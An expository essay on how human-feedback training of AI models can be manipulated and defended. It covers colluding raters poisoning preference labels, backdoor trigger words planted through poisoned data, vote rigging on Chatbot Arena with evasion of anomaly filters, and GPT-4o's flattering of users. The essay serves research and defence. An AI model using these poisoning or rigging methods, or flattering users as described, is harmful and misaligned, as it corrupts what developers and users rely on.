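### How many false labels it takes

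Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer A, and 10% of all the labels (the recorded choices) come from colluders who always choose B. A's share of the labels falls to 0.9 × 70% = 63%, and its log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.53. A still wins, so the trained model would nearly always give A. To make B win, colluders would need more than about 29% of the labels, the same threshold as for a majority vote among raters who are right 70% of the time.

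A group needs far less data to change the result on one topic than across the whole dataset. Suppose only 200 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons concern the side effects of a drug. Raters prefer an accurate answer in 140 of them and a reassuring but false one in the other 60. A group then adds 300 comparisons that favour the false answer, which now leads by 360 to 140. The group supplied 0.3% of all the data but 60% of the data about the drug.

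| Labels | Share for A | A's log-odds | Odds of A against B after ideal training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters only | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 10% of all labels rigged for B | 63% | 0.53 | 205 to 1 |
| 300 rigged labels added to 200 honest ones | 28% | −0.94 | 1 to 12,600 |

In this example, 81 added labels would have been enough to put the false answer ahead. Annotators already assigned to these comparisons could do it by reversing 41 labels, because each reversal takes a vote from the accurate answer and gives it to the false one. Adding 300 labels would be enough even if all 200 honest raters had preferred the accurate answer.

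The calculation assumes that the reward model learns about the drug only from comparisons that mention it. But the other 99,800 comparisons might train it to score careful medical answers higher in general, which would make the false answer harder to promote. The false labels might also make its scores for answers about other drugs less accurate.

It also assumes that the group can choose which comparisons to rate. If the developer assigned comparisons at random, 300 labels would include an average of 0.6 about the drug.

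### Where developers get their ratings

Developers collect some comparisons from hired annotators. Rando and Tramèr used a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which a single annotator wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers. Annotators could therefore pick their own topics, and no second person's choice offset a false one.

Ordinary users rate an AI system's answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes providers as periodically updating their models with this feedback. Because users choose what to ask, a group can concentrate its ratings on one topic. If accounts are easy to create, one person or a set of AI agents can also pose as many users.

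**Public leaderboards** rank models by visitors' votes. Rigged votes can do damage without entering any training data, since they can mislead people choosing a model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a high rank is also valuable advertising, which gives a model's owner a reason to cheat.

#### Community ratings as a reward

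Developers can also train models on ratings that a community produces for its own purposes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method, which it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback, for AI systems that write Community Notes. Three of its authors work on Community Notes at X.

Under the proposal, a reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The developer would use these predictions to estimate the draft's note score, which X uses to decide whether to display a note, and train the AI writer to raise that estimate. Human raters would still decide which notes appear.

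The name now also covers other kinds of community signal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training on preferences derived from citations. It argues that such signals are cheaper than hired annotators and reflect a whole community's judgment. But researchers may cite a paper because it is famous or to refute it, so citations are at best an indirect measure of reliability.

Li and colleagues present a proposal rather than an experiment, and they list several risks. One is "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. Bridging offers little protection if both sides find such a note convincing. Another risk is that AI writers learn one bland style because it offends nobody, so Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try something new.

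The paper doesn't discuss how colluders could manipulate the reward, but the attack from the previous section would also work here. If accounts with faked positions got a misleading note published, the AI writer would learn that notes of this kind appeal to both sides. X can take down a note in seconds, but removing what a model learned from it may require retraining.

Li and colleagues also worry that AI writers could produce more notes than people can rate. That would help colluders, since notes with few honest ratings are the easiest to distort.

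### Experiments with poisoned preferences

Corrupting a model's training data is called *poisoning*. The research on poisoned preferences consists of theorems about simplified models and tests on small language models. It doesn't include an attack on a deployed system.

#### What the theorems establish

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who reverses some of the preference labels in a fixed data set. The developer uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labelled comparisons without building a separate reward model. The main theorems cover *log-linear* models, in which each answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features.

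In these models, reversing a particular label always pushes training by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker therefore needs a set of labels whose pushes add up to the right total. If the model were already exactly as the attacker wanted, the honest data would pull it back with some force. The reversed labels have to cancel that force, and each contributes at most 2β, so

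labels needed ≥ pull of the honest data / (2β)

If the pull is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 50 labels. The pull is a sum over all comparisons, so it normally grows as honest raters supply more data that contradicts the attacker.

Yang and colleagues also prove that no attack that reverses a given number of labels can succeed if the data set meets certain conditions. A data set is more likely to meet them if each comparison has only a small effect and the effects point in different directions. Even if a data set fails these conditions, a successful attack may not exist.

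The researchers' tests on real preference data are small. In a test with 50 comparisons, both of their algorithms found all seven labels that an attacker would have to reverse. A larger test used 401 comparisons and ten reversals. But the researchers set up each test by first choosing which labels to reverse, then defining the attacker's goal as whatever those reversals would achieve, so a solution always existed. The tests therefore show that the algorithms can find an attack when one exists, but not how often manipulators with their own goals could achieve them.

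#### What small-model tests found

Rando and Tramèr simulated dishonest annotators who wanted to plant a secret word in a model, so that anyone who typed it would get harmful answers. Controlling 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer of two answers from 75% to 44% when the prompt contained the word. At 44%, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than the safe one.

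The final language model was harder to corrupt. The attackers had to manipulate about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, to make the secret word work after both rounds of training. That figure is for a developer who uses the same prompts in both rounds. Smaller shares were enough if the attackers wanted harmful answers on only one topic, or if the developer trained on the data more times.

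Hillel and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, a user who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mix of ordinary and malicious feedback.

| Malicious feedback | What it promoted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,000 examples | A false claim about an invented animal | The model chose the claim over the truth 51–65% of the time, up from 5% |
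| 200 of 2,000 examples | Fake financial news | It chose the fake news 81% of the time, against 34% without malicious feedback |
| 100 examples added to 10,000 ordinary ones | Fake financial news | It chose the fake news 73% of the time |
| 200 of 2,000 examples | Insecure program code | 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks contained the flaw |
| 5,000 of 10,000 examples | False claims | 16% of its answers to open-ended questions contained them |

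Most of the large effects appeared when the model had to choose between a true and a false statement. People normally ask chatbots open-ended questions, and in response to these, the model made the false claims about the invented animal and the financial markets only when the malicious feedback was very extensive. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended tasks after just 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does sometimes is easier than teaching it a new fact.

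The results also depended on the training method. The figures in the table come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, they reported 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. These effects are much smaller than those in the table, though the researchers call them comparable, so a developer who uses DPO may face less risk than the main results imply.

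General tests of ability would not have exposed either attack. Poisoned reward models remained accurate on prompts without the secret word, even when 10% of the data was false. Zephyr's scores on a broad knowledge test stayed about the same. Similarly, an attack on a few items barely changed the film recommender's average accuracy.

#### Whether more honest data helps

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, which would mean that developers can't protect a model just by collecting more feedback. Their conclusion seems to contradict a theorem by Nika and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues summarise. Under that theorem, the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

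The drug example suggests how both could be right. If the developer collects another 100,000 comparisons about cooking and travel, the 300 false labels about the drug still outnumber the 200 honest ones. If the new data includes another 200 honest comparisons about the drug, split the same way as the first 200, the false answer's lead falls from 220 to 140. Extra feedback helps to the extent that it concerns what the attackers want to change. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other matters and so doesn't cancel the malicious examples.

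Both sets of tests used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. The percentages are therefore evidence that such attacks can work, but they are a poor guide to how many ratings it would take to change a system like ChatGPT.

### Rigging a public leaderboard

Leaderboards are easier to study because some publish their votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one and then learns which models wrote them. The site applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes to rank models rather than individual answers.

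Hiding model names on voting-based leaderboards is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. However, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. The study also simulated an attack on past votes to see how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank.

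| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker has to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to enter so many prompts because the site picks the models at random, and a given model appears in only about one comparison in 65. Random selection therefore provides much of the leaderboard's protection, as it did for Facebook's survey. Models that already have many votes are also harder to move. Pushing the third-ranked model, which had 77,509 votes, down one place took 3,125 false votes.

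Min and colleagues found that an attacker can use nearly every comparison, despite the random selection. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates all the models' scores together, so a model's rank also depends on votes comparing other models. For instance, if a rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the attacker's favourite may overtake it.

In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 false votes of this kind raised a model by roughly ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it. Min and colleagues say the attack needs only hundreds of votes, but the simulation took about 2,000 per place, so "hundreds" probably applies only where two models have almost the same score.

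#### What Chatbot Arena did about it

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024, and Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on countermeasures. The site already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote, looked for suspicious users and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. It then began adding logins and more tests to keep out bots.

Huang and colleagues estimate that without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, almost all of it for the software that recognises the models. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, so the 206,000 needed to move a model from fifth place to first would cost about $453,000. A large AI company could still afford this, but most hobbyists could not.

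Searching for unusual voters was less effective. An attacker can look normal by voting in line with the public ranking in every comparison that doesn't matter to the attack. The site could catch such attackers by publishing slightly altered scores and seeing whose votes match them, but this would give everyone else a less accurate ranking.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went strongly against the models' past records. Their attack still gained at least six places under the strictest version of this filter. The filter would also discard honest votes for a model that people had underrated.

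### Feedback can mislead a model without any attack

None of these poisoning or vote-rigging studies reports a real coordinated attack on a developer's feedback. In Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is modest reassurance at best, because a successful attack might go unnoticed and outsiders can't check the feedback that companies keep private.

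The best-known case of user feedback misleading a deployed system involved no attackers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that limited flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

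Still, honest ratings could produce this result through RLHF. Suppose 55% of users prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. With β at 0.1, ideal training would turn a model that flatters half the time into one that flatters 88% of the time. Collecting more ratings from the same users would only make the 55% estimate more precise. This is the shared bias described in the first section. Every user may have answered truthfully, since a thumbs-up means that the user liked the answer, not that it was accurate.

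#### Raters who have no settled opinion

Some raters may also have no preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to make this point. In a 1964 study by Converse, for example, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because many had no opinion and answered anyway.

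Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when annotators judge whether an AI answer is harmful or politically neutral, some have no view, and some form one on the spot that depends on how the question is worded. Others have a stable view but understand the question differently. For example, some take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. The researchers accept that people often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

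Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data to measure their effect on the results. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had made random errors in both directions, removing them should have changed the means much less. The researchers found that the inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction, so a larger crowd of similar annotators would not average out the bias.

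The 18.6% isn't an error rate, because nobody knows which set of verdicts was right. Removing the same number of annotators at random might also have flipped some close verdicts. The annotators who remained may differ from those removed in their values as well as their consistency.

The figure is a reason to doubt that majority labels are as secure as they look. If a label depends on which honest annotators took part, a few dishonest ones may also be able to change it. Removing inconsistent annotators won't keep colluders out, because a colluder who always follows the same instructions would be more consistent than many honest annotators.

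## Making learning from human feedback resistant to manipulation

A developer that can't tell which raters are dishonest needs a way to learn from comparisons while limiting the influence of dishonest raters. The usual method, which pools everyone's comparisons, gives even raters acting alone a reason to misreport.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's income or a different reading of the instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule, if every pair of answers is compared equally often and there is plenty of data. An answer's Borda count is the share of choices it wins against each other answer, averaged over all the other answers.

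Voting theorists have long known that Borda count rewards exaggeration. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a medical question. A is detailed, B is brief, and C is nonsense. All the raters prefer both A and B to C, but 55 prefer A to B and 45 prefer B to A. If 11 of B's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, B wins the Borda count instead of A.

| | Honest raters | After 11 raters lie about C |
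|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| A against C | 100–0 | 89–11 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| Borda count of A | 77.5% | 72% |
| Borda count of B | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Borda count of C | 0% | 5.5% |

B now gets the highest score, although most raters still say they prefer A to B. If all 45 of B's supporters lied like this and A's 55 supporters responded by ranking C above B, A would win with 55%, but C, the nonsense answer, would come second with 50%.

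### How much one rater can gain by lying

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want to steer the finished AI system towards their own preferences. The developer chooses *n* comparisons for each of *k* raters to label. A rater values an answer by its features, such as detail and clarity, and gives each feature a personal weight. The developer knows the features and estimates the weights from the rater's choices. It wants the system that benefits the raters most on average.

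Raters can't state how strongly they prefer an answer, but the Bradley–Terry formula estimates it from how consistently they choose that answer. A rater who would honestly pick the more detailed answer 60% of the time can exaggerate this preference by picking it every time.

In one of the paper's examples, two raters each care about only one feature of an answer, which we can call detail for the first rater and clarity for the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on clarity. A gives the raters a total benefit of 1 and B gives them 0.75, so the developer should choose A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike clarity as much as she likes detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Her benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

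A single strategic rater can do much more damage. Suppose ten raters want useful answers, each with a weight of 1, and the developer allows weights of up to 10. Answer A scores 0.99 on usefulness, for a total benefit of 9.9. Answer B is useless, but it gives an eleventh rater a benefit of 0.1 and scores 0.995 on a decorative feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to care about decoration with a weight of 10. B's apparent total is 9.95, so it beats A, although its real total is only 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to prove that one strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. This is a worst case, because the liar can claim a preference as strong as those of all the other raters combined.

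#### The price of strategyproofness

A developer can't remove raters' incentive to lie without giving something up. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and is strategyproof, meaning it never gives anyone a reason to lie, the same voter must always choose the winner. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this theorem also applies to RLHF, because a developer could run an election with any strategyproof training method.

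Suppose the method follows one of ten raters. That rater slightly prefers answer A to answer B, while the other nine want B and get nothing from A. The method chooses A, which gives the raters a total benefit of 1, although B would give them nearly 10. Choosing the rater at random doesn't solve the problem. With *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit, however much data it has.

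#### Taking the median of raters' weights

The researchers get around this result by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every value in those ranges.
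4. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, each rater would do best to report honestly. The system would provide as much of a feature as possible if its median weight were positive, and as little as possible if it were negative. For example, if the median weight on clarity is negative, a rater who wants more clarity gains nothing by exaggerating, because her weight is already above the median and raising it would not change the median.

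Real estimates contain errors, and an error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. This leaves some reason to lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain is

κ × √(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of features, and κ (kappa) is larger when the rater's comparisons are a poor guide to the ways the system could behave. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve the possible gain. The shortfall in average benefit is at most about

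√(*d*/*k*) + κ\* × *k* × √(*d*/*n*)

where κ\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best system's behaviour. The first term arises because the median differs from the mean, and it shrinks as raters join. The second grows with the number of raters unless each of them also labels more. With 10 features, 100 raters and κ\* at 1, each rater would have to label a million comparisons to make the second term as small as the first. The true shortfall may be well below this bound, but the bound offers little reassurance at realistic sizes.

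The assumption about features is also hard to meet, because an answer can't become much more detailed without becoming longer. The developer must also know the relevant features in advance, and raters must value them in a simple additive way.

#### What it does not promise against groups

The guarantee holds whatever the other raters do, but it covers only one rater changing their answers alone. Two raters can still gain by trading votes:

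| | Weight on detail | Weight on humour | Benefit if all are honest | Benefit after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | −3 | −3 | 6 | −6 |
| Total | | | 2 | −2 |

Suppose each feature can be set to 1 or −1. Both medians are −1, so an honest vote gives little detail and little humour. If Raters 1 and 2 agree to ask for more detail and more humour, they get both. Each accepts a small loss on one feature for a large gain on the other, and Rater 3 is left worse off. One person with two accounts could impose the same result.

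Strategyproofness also does not ensure accuracy. A drug company's employee who sincerely wants the AI to call the drug safe is reporting an honest preference, and the method counts it like any other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learned rules for group decisions, still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems.

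### Assuming that some of the data is arbitrary

A developer can instead ignore raters' motives and assume that a fraction ε of the comparisons could contain anything. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow an attacker to inspect the whole data set and then change both the answers and the labels in that fraction of it. Under this assumption, colluders are no harder to handle than careless raters, provided that the two groups together account for no more than a fraction ε of the comparisons.

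The method resembles a trimmed mean. It fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, and refits it to the rest, repeating these steps until the fit stops improving. It then identifies other plausible reward models, and its more general versions choose behaviour that does well even under an unfavourable one.

The loss compared with the best behaviour has the form

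loss ≤ *C* × ε^*a* + *c*/√*N*

for *N* comparisons. More data reduces the second term but not the first, just as recruiting more raters doesn't remove the median's bias when the share of colluders stays the same. The power *a* is close to 1, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on what the researchers assume about how well the data covers the relevant behaviour. If the corrupted share falls from 4% to 1%, the first term shrinks to about a quarter, a half or 71% of its size. *C* also grows with the number of features and steps in the task, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a large model.

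Coverage matters because an attack may concentrate on one topic. In the drug example from the previous section, 300 false comparisons outnumbered 200 honest ones, although they were only 0.3% of the data. A reward model fitted to that data scores the false answer higher. It then assigns the lowest probability to the 140 comparisons that favour the accurate answer, so trimming 0.3% of the data could remove those honest labels and keep the false ones. The strongest bound doesn't apply here because it requires the data to cover every relevant feature well relative to ε.

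*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also treats false labels as outliers, but builds them into the model instead of trimming them. This method also depends on false labels being rare, which they weren't among the comparisons about the drug.

Some guarantees assume that labels are flipped at random, which is a much weaker threat than an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. If 70% of raters prefer A and a random 10% of labels are flipped, A's share falls to 66%. An attacker who chose the 10% would flip only votes for A, reducing its share to 60%. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends direct preference optimisation to a stronger form of label corruption than random flips. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) also covers the case where developers keep collecting comparisons during training.

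The strategic view suits a known panel whose members each have a stake in how the system behaves and give many ratings, such as people chosen to shape a public service's AI assistant. It allows for everyone on the panel being strategic, as long as they act separately. The corruption view suits anonymous feedback, where accounts may be fake and nobody knows what their owners want. It covers organised groups, but only up to a limit the developer has to guess.

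### Giving accurate raters more weight

Neither approach uses what happens after training. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, suppose that a developer collects ratings in rounds and later learns which answers its customers actually preferred. Each rater gives a probability that one answer will be better. After each round, the developer updates the rater's weight:

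new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

In this model, honesty is a rater's best choice because squared error works like the proper scoring rules in peer prediction. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12, so a rater with an average squared error of 0.1 ends up with about twelve times the weight of one with an error of 0.3.

The measure of success is *regret*, the extra error the developer makes compared with relying on the best single rater throughout. As rounds accumulate, the average regret per round approaches zero under the proposed rule, but not under a plain mean or median.

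Hao and Duan also prove that a median rule gives raters a reason to lie. This appears to conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues' result because the two papers assume different motives. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want the system to suit them, while Hao and Duan assume that raters want their own reports to count and so, under a median rule, all try to report whatever the middle value will be.

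That assumption is the method's main weakness against manipulation. A colluder may accept losing influence if the lie changes an answer they care about. With α at 0.12, a rater who has earned twelve times a rival's weight can be as wrong as possible for a whole round and lose only 12% of that weight. The developer also has to find out which answer was better, and customers may not know whether a medical answer was accurate. Hao and Duan tested the rule with real prompts from Reddit, but they generated both the raters' preferences and the correct outcomes at random.

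### Checking annotators when there is no right answer

Developers commonly check annotators' work by having an expert relabel some of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* why this works badly for preferences. In their model, an annotator judges some comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. When two answers are almost equally good, careful people often disagree. If 60% of people prefer A, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected by chance.

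Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some comparisons twice to see whether they give the same answer. The table compares the two checks, assuming that a careful annotator repeats an answer 95% of the time.

| Share judged carefully | Agrees with expert, 60–40 preference | Agrees with expert, 90–10 preference | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 82% | 95% |
| 80% | 51.6% | 75.6% | 86% |
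| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues examined four real preference data sets. On three of them, even an ideal expert check needed 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to tell good work from bad. An annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, so the developer would do better to have the experts label the data themselves. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks.

Checking a reward model's accuracy can fail to reveal corrupted labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping a random 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers took 16% corrupted labels in one model and 33% in another.

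#### What to pay for

Liu and colleagues then ask how the developer should pay annotators if it sees only the results of these checks. A *binary contract* pays a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a threshold. A *linear contract* raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed. They compare both with an ideal case in which the developer can see how careful the annotator is.

With *n* checks, the developer's shortfall from the ideal is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a binary contract, which pays a bonus for reaching a threshold, and to 1/*n* under a linear one. Quadrupling the checks reduces the shortfall to slightly less than half with the bonus, but to a quarter with linear pay. No contract reduces it at a faster rate than the linear one. The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care mainly near the threshold, while an annotator can be careful to any degree.

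Paying annotators for giving the same answer when a question is repeated helps against laziness, which is the problem the model describes, but colluders who answer consistently would still collect full pay. An annotator who remembers the first answer can also repeat it without thinking. Comparing annotators with each other, as in peer prediction, would reward colluders for agreeing.

### Which earlier defences carry over

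Robust averages such as the median need several ratings of the same item, but many preference comparisons have only one label, so taking the median changes nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues can use a median because they apply it to raters' weights instead of individual answers, which requires a lot of data from each rater.

Random assignment also works well for hired annotators, but not for ordinary thumbs-up ratings, because users rate answers to their own questions. The developer could ask randomly chosen users to judge other people's conversations, but would first have to remove private information.

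**Trusted evaluations** are the best defence against raters who agree on a falsehood, if the developer checks the right things. In the drug example, a random check of 1,000 comparisons would include only about five on the drug. The developer can do better by testing the trained model directly on important questions with known answers. This also catches errors that the reward model has spread to questions nobody rated. But the test can't cover every question, and it may miss one about an obscure product.

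Bridging depends on raters judging many of the same items, so that the algorithm can estimate each rater's position. Most preference data has too little overlap for this. A developer could have every annotator judge a shared set of comparisons or, as Li and colleagues propose, train on Community Notes ratings.

No method in this table has been shown to stop an organised group from changing a deployed language model:

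| Method | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Median of raters' weights | One strategic rater at a time | Proofs |
| Trimming unlikely comparisons (Mandal and colleagues) | An arbitrary fraction of the data | Proofs and a simulated grid world |
| Reweighting by accuracy | Raters who want influence | Proofs and a simulation with invented preferences |
| Repeated comparisons | Careless annotators | Proofs and calculations from real preference data |
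| Distributional preference learning | Disagreement that the data doesn't explain | Tests on language-model reward models |

### Real minorities look like outliers

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of an AI assistant that helps students apply to college to illustrate the danger of following the majority. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

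Suppose 80 of 100 users find a mention of the grant slightly annoying, a harm of 1 each, and the other 20 are low-income students who need it, a benefit of 20 each. Mentioning the grant does 320 more good than harm, but loses the comparison 80–20. Several of the defences above make this worse. Trimming the least likely 10% of labels would remove half of the students' votes and leave the result at 80–10. A median would not reflect any of the 20. Reweighting raters by customers' preferences would gradually reduce the influence of a rater who spoke for the students.

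Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When the range is wide, the developer can see that people may be judging the answer differently for reasons the data doesn't record.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the mixture without data on which group had provided each label. The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so an answer scored well only if it looked acceptable under both standards. The resulting reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to trick it, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

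Scoring by the bottom of the range makes suppression easier, as Tournesol's use of the 20th percentile does, because a group can lower an accurate answer's score just by creating disagreement about it. The test didn't measure this effect. Scoring this way would also penalize answers for mentioning the grant.

The developer can't settle such cases just by analysing the comparisons better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in hidden ways, no method can always determine from comparisons alone which answer does the most good on average. As in the hospital case, the developer also can't tell from the labels which people need the grant and which are colluders pretending to need it. The developer has to find out why people disagree, for instance by asking raters about their circumstances. The assistant could then ask students about their family's income and mention the grant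 to those who might qualify, so that they no longer have to outvote the other 80.
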